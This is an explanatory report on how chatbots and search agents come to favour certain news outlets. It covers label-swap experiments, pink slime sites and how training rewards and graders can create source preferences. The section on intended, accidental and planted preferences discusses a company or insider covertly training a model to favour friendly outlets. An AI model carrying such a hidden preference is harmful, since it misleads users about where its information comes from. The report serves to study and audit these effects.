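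The questions also differed. Few of the people in Yang's data asked about politics, whereas FDD asked only about three conflicts in which governments run large propaganda efforts. If 1% of the questions to a chatbot concerned subjects that pink slime sites cover, and it cited such a site in half of its answers to them, those sites would appear in 0.5% of all its answers and would be hard to notice in a broad audit.

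The lists of sites also differ. Yang counts Al Jazeera as an ordinary left-leaning outlet, while Siskind counts it as propaganda. New sites are a bigger problem because Yang's quality scores come from a list published in 2023, which can't include the 21 pink slime sites that NewsGuard says launched in 2026. If an audit reports quality only for rated sites, citing an unrated pink slime site doesn't lower the score.

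Audits that use an API, such as Yang's and Ceron and colleagues', may also understate how often the public sees state media. When FDD repeated some of its questions through an API, it found far fewer state-aligned sources than on the websites. Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the neutral Gaza questions, down from 70%, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to two. Siskind could not explain the gap.

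### Source labels in chatbots

NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has displayed its ratings next to the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. The seven chatbots that NewsGuard audited had no such warning built in. NewsGuard's own chatbot uses only about 12,000 vetted sources and shares half its profits with the publishers it cites, according to Straight Arrow News' *This chatbot wants to be your newsfeed*. NewsGuard says readers can also look up its ratings of news sites in the chatbot.

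Siskind wants AI companies to keep their own lists of state-aligned media, label those outlets in citations and rank them below independent sources. She argues that people should help compile the lists, because the models make mistakes. When FDD asked Claude to identify the state-aligned outlets among the study's sources, it missed Iran's Press TV and added Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't one of the sources.

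Lists of pink slime sites are harder to keep up to date because owners can start new sites quickly. Someone registered the website of The Alaska Independent on 30 May 2026, during a close Senate race. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet, reported on 7 August that a group called American Independent Media was behind it. A chatbot that relied on such reporting to label sites could not have warned users about this one for the first ten weeks.

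## Whether models favour outlets by name

The training data of a model trained before May 2026 will include many mentions of *The New York Times* and Fox News, often with opinions about them, but none of The Alaska Independent, which did not exist yet. The model could therefore pick an article because of the outlet's name, even when a rival's article is just as good. This preference is hard to detect from citation data because famous outlets also tend to rank higher in search indexes, so researchers test for it by controlling what the model reads.

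### Separating the name from the text

In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a model two articles about the same event and asks it to choose or cite one. The researcher then repeats the test with the outlets' names hidden, and again with the names exchanged (a label swap). The articles' text stays the same, so any consistent change in the model's choices must come from the names.

Suppose a model's skew towards left-leaning articles is the sum of a part due to the text, *t*, and a part due to the names, *n*. The skew is *t* + *n* with the names shown and *t* with them hidden. After a swap, the left-leaning article carries the right-leaning outlet's name, so the skew is *t* − *n*. Therefore

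$$n = \frac{\text{shown} - \text{swapped}}{2} \qquad t = \frac{\text{shown} + \text{swapped}}{2}$$

The version with hidden names provides a check, since its result should be close to *t*.

Models also tend to favour items in certain positions. If a model picks the first article 60% of the time and the left-leaning one always comes first, the result will look like a political preference. Researchers can control for this by showing each pair of articles in both orders, or by rotating a list of ten over ten runs so that each item appears once in every position.

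A label swap can also produce odd combinations. An article that says "a spokesman told CNN" looks strange under the Fox News name, and a model might avoid it for that reason.

### Pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning articles

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, ran this experiment on political news. They collected articles from throughout 2024 on the AllSides website, which groups reports on the same event by political lean. Their dataset, AllSides-2024, has 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning passage of about 89 words, drawn from 169 outlets in all. GPT-4o wrote the questions so that both passages would answer them. Three people checked a sample of 50 pairs and, by majority vote, judged the two passages equally relevant in 47.

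The researchers told five models to answer each question and cite exactly one passage. They showed each pair in both orders and ran the whole test five times. Their citation preference index is

$$\frac{L - R}{L + R} \times 100$$

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning passages. It is 0 if a model cites both sides equally and 100 if it cites only the left. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for *t* and *n* to the paper's figures.

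| | Names shown | Names hidden | Names swapped | Due to text | Due to names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

All five models cited left-leaning sources more often when they could see the outlets' names. For four of them, names account for more than half of the skew, and swapping the names reversed it. The paper's title doesn't fit GPT-4o, because the text accounts for nearly two thirds of its skew. The results with hidden names are all within one point of the estimated effect of the text, so simply adding the effects of names and text seems to describe the data well.

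Dai and colleagues suggest that larger models are more biased because they recognise outlets better. That explanation fits the two Qwen models, but not GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The names had slightly less effect on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o's larger skew came entirely from the text of the passages. The left-leaning passages may have answered the questions slightly better, and a check of 50 pairs is too small to rule that out.

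Outlet names have a real but modest effect on what models cite. Qwen2.5 14B's index of 10.64 means 55.3 left-leaning citations for every 44.7 right-leaning ones, or 24% more, not 10.64% more as the paper states. Yang's audit of AI products found at least 20 left-leaning citations for every right-leaning one. A 24% preference could explain only a small part of that ratio, even allowing for the different scales.

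The researchers also ran six retrieval methods on the same pairs. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how well their words match the query, and the other five were models that compare texts by meaning. Their indexes ranged from −2.8 to 1.6 with the names shown. Swapping the names changed them by at most 1.6 points, compared with 6 to 14 points for the language models. Search engines also rank pages by links, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary search is free of this skew.

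The wording of a question had more influence than the names. When GPT-4o wrote questions from the left-leaning passage alone, GPT-4o mini's index rose from 6.8 to 19.4. With questions from the right-leaning passage, it fell to −13.1. A question written from one passage naturally suits that passage. The right-leaning questions also reversed the names' effect on GPT-4o mini and Llama, which cited a passage more often if it carried a right-leaning outlet's name. The paper says its main pattern holds for slanted questions, but for these two models it holds only for the left-leaning ones. The two models may associate a question's slant with outlets of the same lean.

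GPT-4o classified outlets as left-leaning or right-leaning with 99.8% accuracy from their names, but with only 63.6% accuracy from the text of an article, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't establish that politics drives the preference, because a model that associates CNN with the left may also associate it with good reporting, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Three articles about each of 3,855 events

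*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included outlets in the political centre. The researchers gave three AllSides articles about each of 3,855 events, one each from the left, centre and right, to twelve models from six developers. Each model had to choose one article and explain why. The researchers balanced the order of the articles and tested each model with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped between sides.

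Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, mostly in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets. When articles from right-leaning outlets carried the names of left-leaning or centrist ones, the models still tended to choose according to the names. Khan and colleagues conclude that models choose right-leaning articles less often even without the names, and that the names widen the gap.

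Another part of the study attached different outlets' names to two versions of a news story with the same meaning and asked models which had higher journalistic standards. Most of the larger models consistently favoured some outlets, and their rankings were similar. But the question invites a model to consider reputation, because the outlet's name is the only evidence about standards when the stories are otherwise equal. The AllSides experiment is closer to what an AI product does, because its articles differ in content.

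A model's preference can also depend on how an outlet's name appears. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the full name, but in only 53% when shown the account name @apfactcheck. Results from tests that use an outlet's full name may therefore not apply to a product that shows the model only web addresses. Khan and colleagues also warn that impostors could exploit names that look like those of trusted outlets.

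Asking a model which outlets it prefers does not reliably show which ones it will choose. Rankings from direct questions matched the models' actual choices closely in some cases and poorly in others, and the stated preferences were usually stronger than those shown in the choices.

### Where the rankings might come from

Small models showed much weaker preferences than larger models from the same developer. This would be expected if models learn outlets' reputations from their training data, because small models have less capacity to store such details. The strong agreement between larger models also suggests that the preferences come from training data, since developers train on much of the same web text.

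Khan and colleagues tested one simple version of this explanation. They searched ten large text collections of the kind used for pretraining and counted how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News had a high count and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

This means raw frequency can't be the whole explanation, but reputation still could be. A document accusing Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one praising the BBC for upholding them. A better test would classify documents by what they say about the outlet.

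Post-training seems to matter as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a DeepSeek model started from the same pretrained Llama model. Meta trained its version to follow instructions, while DeepSeek trained the other on answers from its reasoning model, R1. The two had markedly different source preferences, which their shared pretraining can't explain. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models and doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Song, Park and colleagues have since created such preferences deliberately by training models on choices between products.

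### Invented newspapers and government offices

Even an unknown site's name suggests what kind of source it is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether this is enough to influence a model. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, such as two birth dates for the same person, and attributed each fact to a made-up government office, newspaper, social media user or named individual.

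The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and measured how much the sources changed each model's answer:

$$SP = P(\text{fact A} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{fact A} \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model gives one of two birth dates a probability of 0.60 when neither has a source. If the probability rises to 0.75 when a registry office supplies that date and a social media user supplies the other, the score is the difference, 0.15. Subtracting the 0.60 removes any preference for the date itself. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders.

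The models' combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulations. The order mostly held when the models had the option of saying that the question had no answer, although most models rarely used it.

So a model could favour an invented newspaper over a named person just because the name sounded like a newspaper's. This may help partisan sites such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, although Schuster and colleagues didn't test real sites.

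Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also make models prefer it to the claim from a more credible one. A network of sites that all publish the same story could exploit this. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

### Agents that search the web

The experiments described so far gave models a fixed set of texts. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let twelve models search the live web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers, but none for news. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model chose as many as it liked based on their titles, short excerpts and web addresses. It could not open the pages.

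Live results differ in quality, so the researchers compared only results that met the same user requirements. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, then estimated how much more or less often each model chose a given source than the average source.

Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs showed a statistically significant preference for or against the source. The median preference was 15 percentage points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. *The New York Times* was among the 20 most common sources in shopping searches, presumably for its product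 reviews, and most models neither favoured nor avoided it.

The researchers then compared pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other. They measured how often a model chose the worse result, counting only the cases in which it chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
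| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The gap between 68% and 2% doesn't measure the effect of names alone. Many of the avoided sources were sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and someone who wants to buy a kettle may reasonably prefer a shop's page to a video about it, even if both mention the same features. Song and colleagues also used the same runs to classify sources as favoured or avoided and to measure the gap, which may exaggerate it.

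Their label swap avoids the first problem by keeping the titles and excerpts fixed. They paired results that met the same requirements, one from a favoured source and one from an avoided source, and swapped the source labels. In all 36 combinations of model and domain, the model selected a result more often when it was labelled with the favoured source. The median increase was about 40 percentage points for shopping, 14 for scholarly papers and 12 for hotels. Three of the hotel increases were small or uncertain enough to be due to chance.

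In a separate test with eleven of the models, the researchers hid the sources in the original lists and then restored them in two steps. Restoring the web addresses first produced most of the effect, and then restoring the source names in the titles and excerpts added little. An AI product that removes an outlet's name from a headline but leaves its address visible would therefore probably not reduce the model's preference much.

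The twelve models include some from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so source preferences haven't disappeared as models have improved. But the size of the effect varied greatly between domains, and none of these figures can be used to estimate the effect for news.

### When trusting a name is reasonable

People also use reputation to judge a report that they can't check, and they are often right to. Suppose 95% of outlet A's reports are accurate, compared with 80% of outlet B's. The odds that a report is accurate are then 19 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B. After reading a text, a careful reader would update these odds:

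$$\text{new odds} = \text{outlet's odds} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{accurate})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{inaccurate})}$$

The last term measures how strongly the text suggests accuracy. B's text would have to provide 4.75 times as much support as A's to make up for B's worse record (19/4 = 4.75). A full article that links to court documents might provide that much, but two lines in a search result rarely will. If the excerpts look equally good, a model that can cite only one should choose A every time, even though A is only 15 percentage points more reliable. A strong preference for one source therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is unreasonable.

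If models use names this way, the preference should weaken when the text provides the missing information. Song and colleagues tested this on product searches where the user had set a price limit but the results gave no price. Models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. The researchers then added the same price, within the user's limit, to both results. In separate versions of the test, they gave the models one of two instructions about the shops. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop's result.

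| | No price given | Same price added | Told the web address says nothing about price | Told the avoided shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price weakened the preference in every model, so the models were partly using the shop's name in place of missing information. Measured from an even split, the preference fell by three quarters in Tulu but only 6% in Qwen. The remaining preference could still be partly reasonable, because a shop's name also gives some information about delivery and returns, and the two results may have differed in other ways.

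Missing information also affects how to interpret the 68%. The judging model counted a requirement as met only if the title or excerpt showed that it was, so a hotel with a pool would fail a pool requirement if neither mentioned the pool. Some of the "worse" results may therefore have been just as good, and a model that relied on a familiar source when details were missing may have made the right choice.

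Other results are harder to defend as careful judgment, because a consistent estimate of reliability would not change with the wording. When Khan and colleagues described news sources by age instead of name, models often responded differently to "K years old" than to "established in year Y", although the two phrases mean the same. GPT-4.1 mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories.

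The argument from reliability applies to news only when the facts are uncertain. In one of Dai and colleagues' pairs, CNN Business and Fox Business report the same official figures, 216,000 new jobs and 3.7% unemployment. The question is only about those two numbers, so citing the more reputable outlet can't make the answer more accurate, though readers may trust the link more. The argument is much stronger for a contested claim that only one outlet has reported. None of these studies ran a news version of the price test, which could add the same supporting evidence, such as a link to the official figures, to both articles and measure whether the preference shrank.

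### Instructions and hidden names

Telling a model to be fair seems to do little to reduce its bias. Dai and colleagues asked models to keep their citations unbiased, and in another version to analyse each passage for political bias first. The skew to the left grew in nearly every case. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

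In Song and colleagues' shopping test, telling models that a web address had no relation to price barely changed their choices, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced the preference in all five models. The second instruction replaces one possibly false assumption about a shop with another, and the product team has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

Hiding outlets' names would remove the direct effect of the names, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because names also help a model recognise unreliable sites. Without them, a model choosing between two short excerpts might be unable to tell the Associated Press from a site that copies its style. In their test, hiding the names removed less than half of GPT-4o's skew.

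## How training rewards can create a preference for certain sources

Swapping source labels can't show where a model's preference for certain sources came from. The model may have picked up outlets' reputations in pretraining, and it may also have learned to favor some outlets in post-training because choosing them earned more reward, even if nobody intended that.

### What a training environment contains

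A training environment for browsing consists of tasks, a search tool, a collection of pages and a grader. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one. The tasks were factual questions with known answers, the collection was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the search tool returned three passages for each query. The grader was a short program that gave a reward of 1 if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

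In each practice attempt, the model reasons about the question and writes a query. The software pauses the model, inserts the retrieved passages and lets it continue until it answers or runs out of allowed actions. Training then makes the model's reasoning, queries and answer more or less likely, depending on the reward. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of this step because the model had not written them.

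A small Qwen model trained with this method answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for a Qwen model of the same size that searched once and had no such training. The trained model also learned to search more often.

Search-R1 can't teach a model to prefer one newspaper to another, because every page comes from Wikipedia. The instructions in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tell the model that it can call a search engine, but the tool searches KILT, a fixed collection also based on Wikipedia. A model trained in either setup might learn to write queries that suit an encyclopedia and keep writing them on the open web.

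Companies train commercial agents in broadly similar ways. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) covers deep research, an agent that reads many websites and writes a report. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another model graded the responses.

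### When the answers sit on certain sites

A reward for correct answers can favour an outlet even if the grader never sees the outlet's name. In the common method that compares several attempts at the same question, attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that question. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

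In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reads outlet A in four attempts and gets three right. It reads outlet B in the other four and gets one right. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1 and each wrong one −1. The scores total +2 for the attempts that used A and −2 for those that used B. After training on many such questions, the model will tend to open A.

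Learning this is useful if A reports the facts more fully. But A may have the answers only because of how the team built the tasks. Suppose the team writes 1,000 questions from one news agency's reports because they are easy to collect. The agency's site will contain every answer, while other outlets' sites will contain only some of them. The model may then keep choosing the agency even when asked about a local election that the agency barely covered.

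The collection of pages used in training can also affect which sources the model prefers. If a newspaper's crawler block keeps it out of that collection, the model can never earn a reward by reading it. The newspaper might later license its articles for use in the finished product, but the model would have had no practice in looking for them.

Some environments use invented websites, and their builders decide which sites deserve trust. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes small artificial internets for testing agents, where 43% of sites have low credibility. The researchers set each site's publishing rate independently of its credibility so that a model can't do well just by trusting the sites with the most articles. Real news collections lack this safeguard, and a few agencies and large papers may supply much of their content.

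What a model learns about sites also depends on how training divides credit among the actions in an attempt. According to *STAMP* (2026), most methods for search agents spread the reward evenly over every action. A visit to a useless page therefore gets as much credit as the visit that found the answer, although these errors should mostly cancel out over many attempts. STAMP gives credit to the search or page view that first found the evidence. That should reduce the credit for useless visits, but it also ties the reward more closely to the sites that contain the evidence.

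### A preference made in the laboratory

Song and colleagues tested whether a link between source and quality in the training data is enough to create a source preference. They trained three models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, to choose the better of two products for a shopper. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate grader and trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

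In each of the 5,000 training pairs, the better product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other, and this alone determined the preferred response. The researchers removed the real shops' names and labelled the products with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto was the source of the better product in 80% of pairs in one version of the data, 50% in another and 20% in the third. The product descriptions and correct choices were identical in all three versions.

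The test used new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions. The researchers repeated the experiment with two more pairs of invented names, and then with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen in equal pairs | Amazon chosen in equal pairs |
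|---|---|---|
| Before this training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | About 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models learned to favour or avoid a name they had never seen before, although the training never rewarded them for choosing it. They could have ignored the names, since the descriptions contained enough information to identify the better product. Balanced data also removed the models' existing preference for Amazon, and the 20% version reversed it.

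The percentages don't measure how strong each preference was. Song and colleagues counted a source as chosen if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative, however small the difference. A model that leaned very slightly towards Kelto in every pair would have scored 100%.

This is good evidence that preference training can create a source preference by accident. It is weaker evidence about commercial search products, because the models were small and did no searching of their own, the task was shopping, and the test closely followed the training format.

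The experiment doesn't establish where existing preferences came from either. Song and colleagues found that models tend to prefer sources whose items meet more of users' requirements on average. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for scholarly papers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Models may have encountered the same pattern in training, but the researchers say their analysis can't confirm this. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which a model's choices become training data and strengthen the preference that produced them.

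A developer could check for the same problem in news data by counting how often each outlet appears in the preferred and rejected answers. But if Reuters really is more accurate than a rival, balancing those counts would remove some of the evidence for that from the training data, and a short excerpt may not contain enough information to replace it.

### Rewards for citations and for restricted searches

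Some developers reward the use of sources directly. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on the live web with a reward called CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards). Before training, a language model divides each complicated question into single facts that the agent has to establish. A grading model then reads the agent's response. It gives credit for a fact only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The total reward is

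$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of facts that earned credit, divided by the highest share in the group of attempts. A correct answer therefore earns 0.7 with no supported facts and up to 1 with good support, while a wrong answer earns nothing however well it cites. The researchers consider at most 20 cited addresses per response, so that an agent can't raise its reward by citing huge numbers of pages.

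Agents trained with CaRR did better than those rewarded only for correct answers. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the larger agent scored 24.8% with CaRR and 18.9% without it.

CaRR could disadvantage some outlets even though it doesn't name any. The grading model checks citations against text the agent saw, including search excerpts and pages it opened. If a newspaper has a paywall, the excerpt may not be enough to support the fact, while a free rewrite on another site would earn full credit. An agent could therefore learn to cite the rewrite. Reputable news sites also block AI crawlers more often, so the same reward could teach a model to avoid some of the best outlets. The researchers didn't test for this, and their training questions came from a database of linked facts, so the effect on news is a guess.

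*SOAR* (2026) instead checks whether the source an agent says it used matches its evidence. This rewards the agent for reporting its sources accurately, whichever ones it chose.

**WebFilter**, a system by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, comes closer to rewarding a choice of website. It encourages a model to narrow its searches with operators such as "site:", which limits the results to one website. It also instructs the model to prioritize trusted domains, giving wikipedia.org and the Chinese government's gov.cn as examples.

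For a properly formatted response that earns any credit for its answer or its searches, the reward is

$$R = 0.4\,z + 0.2\,c + 0.4\,F$$

where *z* is 1 if a grading model accepts the answer, *c* is 1 if it judges that the operators improved the search, and *F* measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. An answer that matches the reference word for word gets 0.8 without useful operators and 1 with them. If the response would otherwise earn nothing, using any operator still earns 0.1.

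When rewarded for using operators, the model used them in over 75% of its queries, compared with under 10% without the reward. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, rose from 64.9 to 73.1 on one small test set but fell from 41.2 to 40.1 on another.

WebFilter's reward doesn't specify a website, and a query earns the same 0.1 for using "AND" as for using "site:". The model's choice of site must therefore come from its instructions, its existing associations and its experience of which sites led to rewards. In one example, it limited a search for film release dates to imdb.com. In another, it searched only Wikipedia, found nothing and removed the restriction.

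Restricting a search to certain sites can skew citations more than preferring some results over others, because the excluded outlets never appear. WebFilter was trained and tested on general knowledge questions, for which Wikipedia is often a sensible choice. If a model also restricted its news searches, and searched only gov.cn for a story about the Chinese government, it would find only the government's account.

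### How far a small bonus can go

Suppose that a reward includes a small bonus for citing one outlet. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Jin and colleagues use a common form of this penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Applied to a single choice between outlets, their objective is to find the probabilities $p_i$ that maximise

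$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of choosing outlet *i* before training, $p_i$ is the probability afterwards, and $r_i$ is the average reward for choosing it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outlet to another can't improve the total. This requires $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/q_i)$ to be the same for every outlet, which gives

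$$p_i \propto q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

If all outlets earn the same reward except that one gets a bonus *b*, and its share before training was *q*, its new share is

$$p = \frac{q\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

| Share before training | b/β = 0.5 | b/β = 1 | b/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 45.1% |
| 40% | 52.4% | 64.4% | 83.1% |

The bonus multiplies the outlet's odds by the same factor whatever its starting share. That factor is about 2.7 when *b*/β is 1. In percentage points, an already popular outlet gains much more than an obscure one. If β is 0.1, a ratio of 1 means a bonus of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer in Search-R1.

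These figures apply only if the outlet is about as useful as its rivals. If choosing it makes the model's answer correct 5 percentage points less often, average reward falls by 0.05, so a bonus of 0.1 gives a net gain of only 0.05.

The formula assumes that training continues until it reaches the best possible compromise, whereas real training stops earlier and limits the size of each step. It also treats the choice of outlet as a single decision, although an agent makes many related decisions when it writes queries, opens pages and adds links. The table is therefore a better guide to the general pattern than to how any particular product will behave.

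Some common methods could make the effect larger. If a model answers a question correctly in all eight attempts, each earns 1. If four of them earn an extra 0.01 for citing the favoured outlet, the mean reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The formula for $A_i$ then gives those four attempts a score of +1 and the others −1, the same scores that correct and wrong answers received in the earlier example. A tiny bonus can thus have a large influence on questions the model already answers reliably, because it is the only difference in reward between the attempts.

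Other methods have no KL penalty. Lin and colleagues describe one, DAPO, which omits the penalty because models that learn to reason at length may have to move far from their starting point. The training objective for CaRR also omits it. Without the penalty, the formula no longer applies, and a bonus that did not reduce accuracy would keep pushing the outlet's share towards 100% for as long as training continued.

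### The tastes of graders and voters

A grading model's own preferences can add a bonus for certain sources even when none is written into the reward. This matters most when the grader has to judge how an answer uses its sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes graders that consider whether sources are independent and how an answer handles conflicts between them. When the researchers trained a model on this reward alone, with its search results fixed, its average rating from an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

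Such a grader can teach a model to treat five copies of one agency report as a single source, which would be an improvement. But when two outlets disagree, the grader needs a way to decide which one the answer should follow. If the outlets' names are visible to it, it may rely on the same preferences that appear in label-swap tests, and the model it trains will learn them.

The risk is smaller when the grader has a reference answer, as in CaRR and WebFilter. Grading open-ended reports, like those in deep research's training, depends more on the grader's judgment. If a grader gives reports that cite a famous newspaper an extra 0.05 on average and β is 0.05, the ratio *b*/β is 1, which in the idealised formula raises a 10% share to 23.2%. A developer could reduce the risk by hiding the outlets' names from the grader, but the grader would then be less able to recognise an unreliable source.

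**User votes.** Companies can also train models on users' choices between answers. If users preferred answers that cited outlets they liked, a model trained on their votes would learn to cite those outlets. In Yang's data, however, votes were not significantly linked to the lean or quality of the cited outlets. Yang also cites an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations increased people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid.

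Votes like these probably wouldn't create a strong preference for particular outlets. They also wouldn't correct one, since a model that cited the same five outlets in every answer would lose few votes for it. So a company can't rely on user votes to train its model to cite reliable or varied news sources.

The result doesn't rule out small effects. Even a simple count of the 1,534 votes that Yang analysed has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a 52% to 48% preference for answers that cite a certain kind of outlet. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Yang used and which developers often use to turn votes into rewards, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(52/48), or 0.08. With β at 0.1, the ratio *b*/β is 0.8, and full training would multiply the odds of citing such outlets by 2.2. A company with millions of votes could pick up an effect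 this small and amplify it without noticing.

The votes also contain little information about right-leaning outlets, which received only about 1% of the news citations. Few of the questions concerned politics, and users might care more about which outlets are cited in an answer about an election than in one about headphones.

### Intended, accidental and planted preferences

Developers may intend the source preferences that rewards create. For example, a developer may want a model to use election offices for voting rules, or to avoid sites that have published false health advice. WebFilter's instruction to prefer certain domains is open and has a stated purpose. People can disagree with such a choice, but they can examine it if the developer publishes it.

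An accidental preference arises when the reward unintentionally favours certain sources, perhaps because of where the tasks came from, which pages were free to read or what the grading model scored highly. The developer may not know the model has the preference. If the developer finds it and keeps it because it suits the company, the preference becomes intended.

Someone could also plant a preference covertly. A company's leaders might have its products favour friendly outlets without telling users, or an employee or outside supplier who influences the training might add a preference without telling the company. None of the training studies described here found a planted preference in a commercial product. The possibility still deserves attention because Song and colleagues' results show that training data can create a preference without containing any instruction to favour a source.

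Their experiment also illustrates why anyone's intentions can't be inferred from the model's behaviour. The researchers deliberately gave one source the better product in 80% of pairs, but a team could end up with the same proportion by collecting real product data carelessly. A model trained on either dataset would learn the same preference, and its citations would look the same.

Internal records, such as the reward code, the grader's instructions and the history of changes to the training data, could show whether someone asked for the preference and who knew about it. An outside auditor with access only to the product can at best find signs that training rewarded certain sources, and would need other evidence to say why.

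A developer may be able to weaken a preference without knowing what caused it. Song and colleagues didn't know why their models favoured Amazon, but training on balanced pairs still removed the preference.

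## What a rewarded source preference would look like in citation data

An auditor can't tell from citation counts alone whether training rewarded a model for citing an outlet, because search rankings, crawler blocks and contracts can also raise the outlet's share of citations. The auditor has to run tests in which these causes would produce different results.

The table gives those predictions for a skew towards one outlet. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training. The fixed list contains full articles that every model can read.

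| | Reputation learned in pretraining | Change of search index | Crawler block | Licence or product ranking rule | Reward in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a fixed result list | Yes | No | No | Only if the product's instructions contain the rule | Usually |
| Follows the name in a label swap | Yes | No | No | Only if the instructions name the outlet | Yes, if the model learned the name |
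| Shows in the agent's own queries | Possibly | Not in its first query | Not in its first query | Only through the instructions | Possibly |
| Appears between checkpoints before and after the rewarded stage | No, though it may grow | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rival companies' models share it | Largely | If they use the same index | If the publisher blocks them too | Rarely | Rarely |
| Begins at a contract date | No | No | No, but a block may end then | Yes | No, it begins with a new model version |

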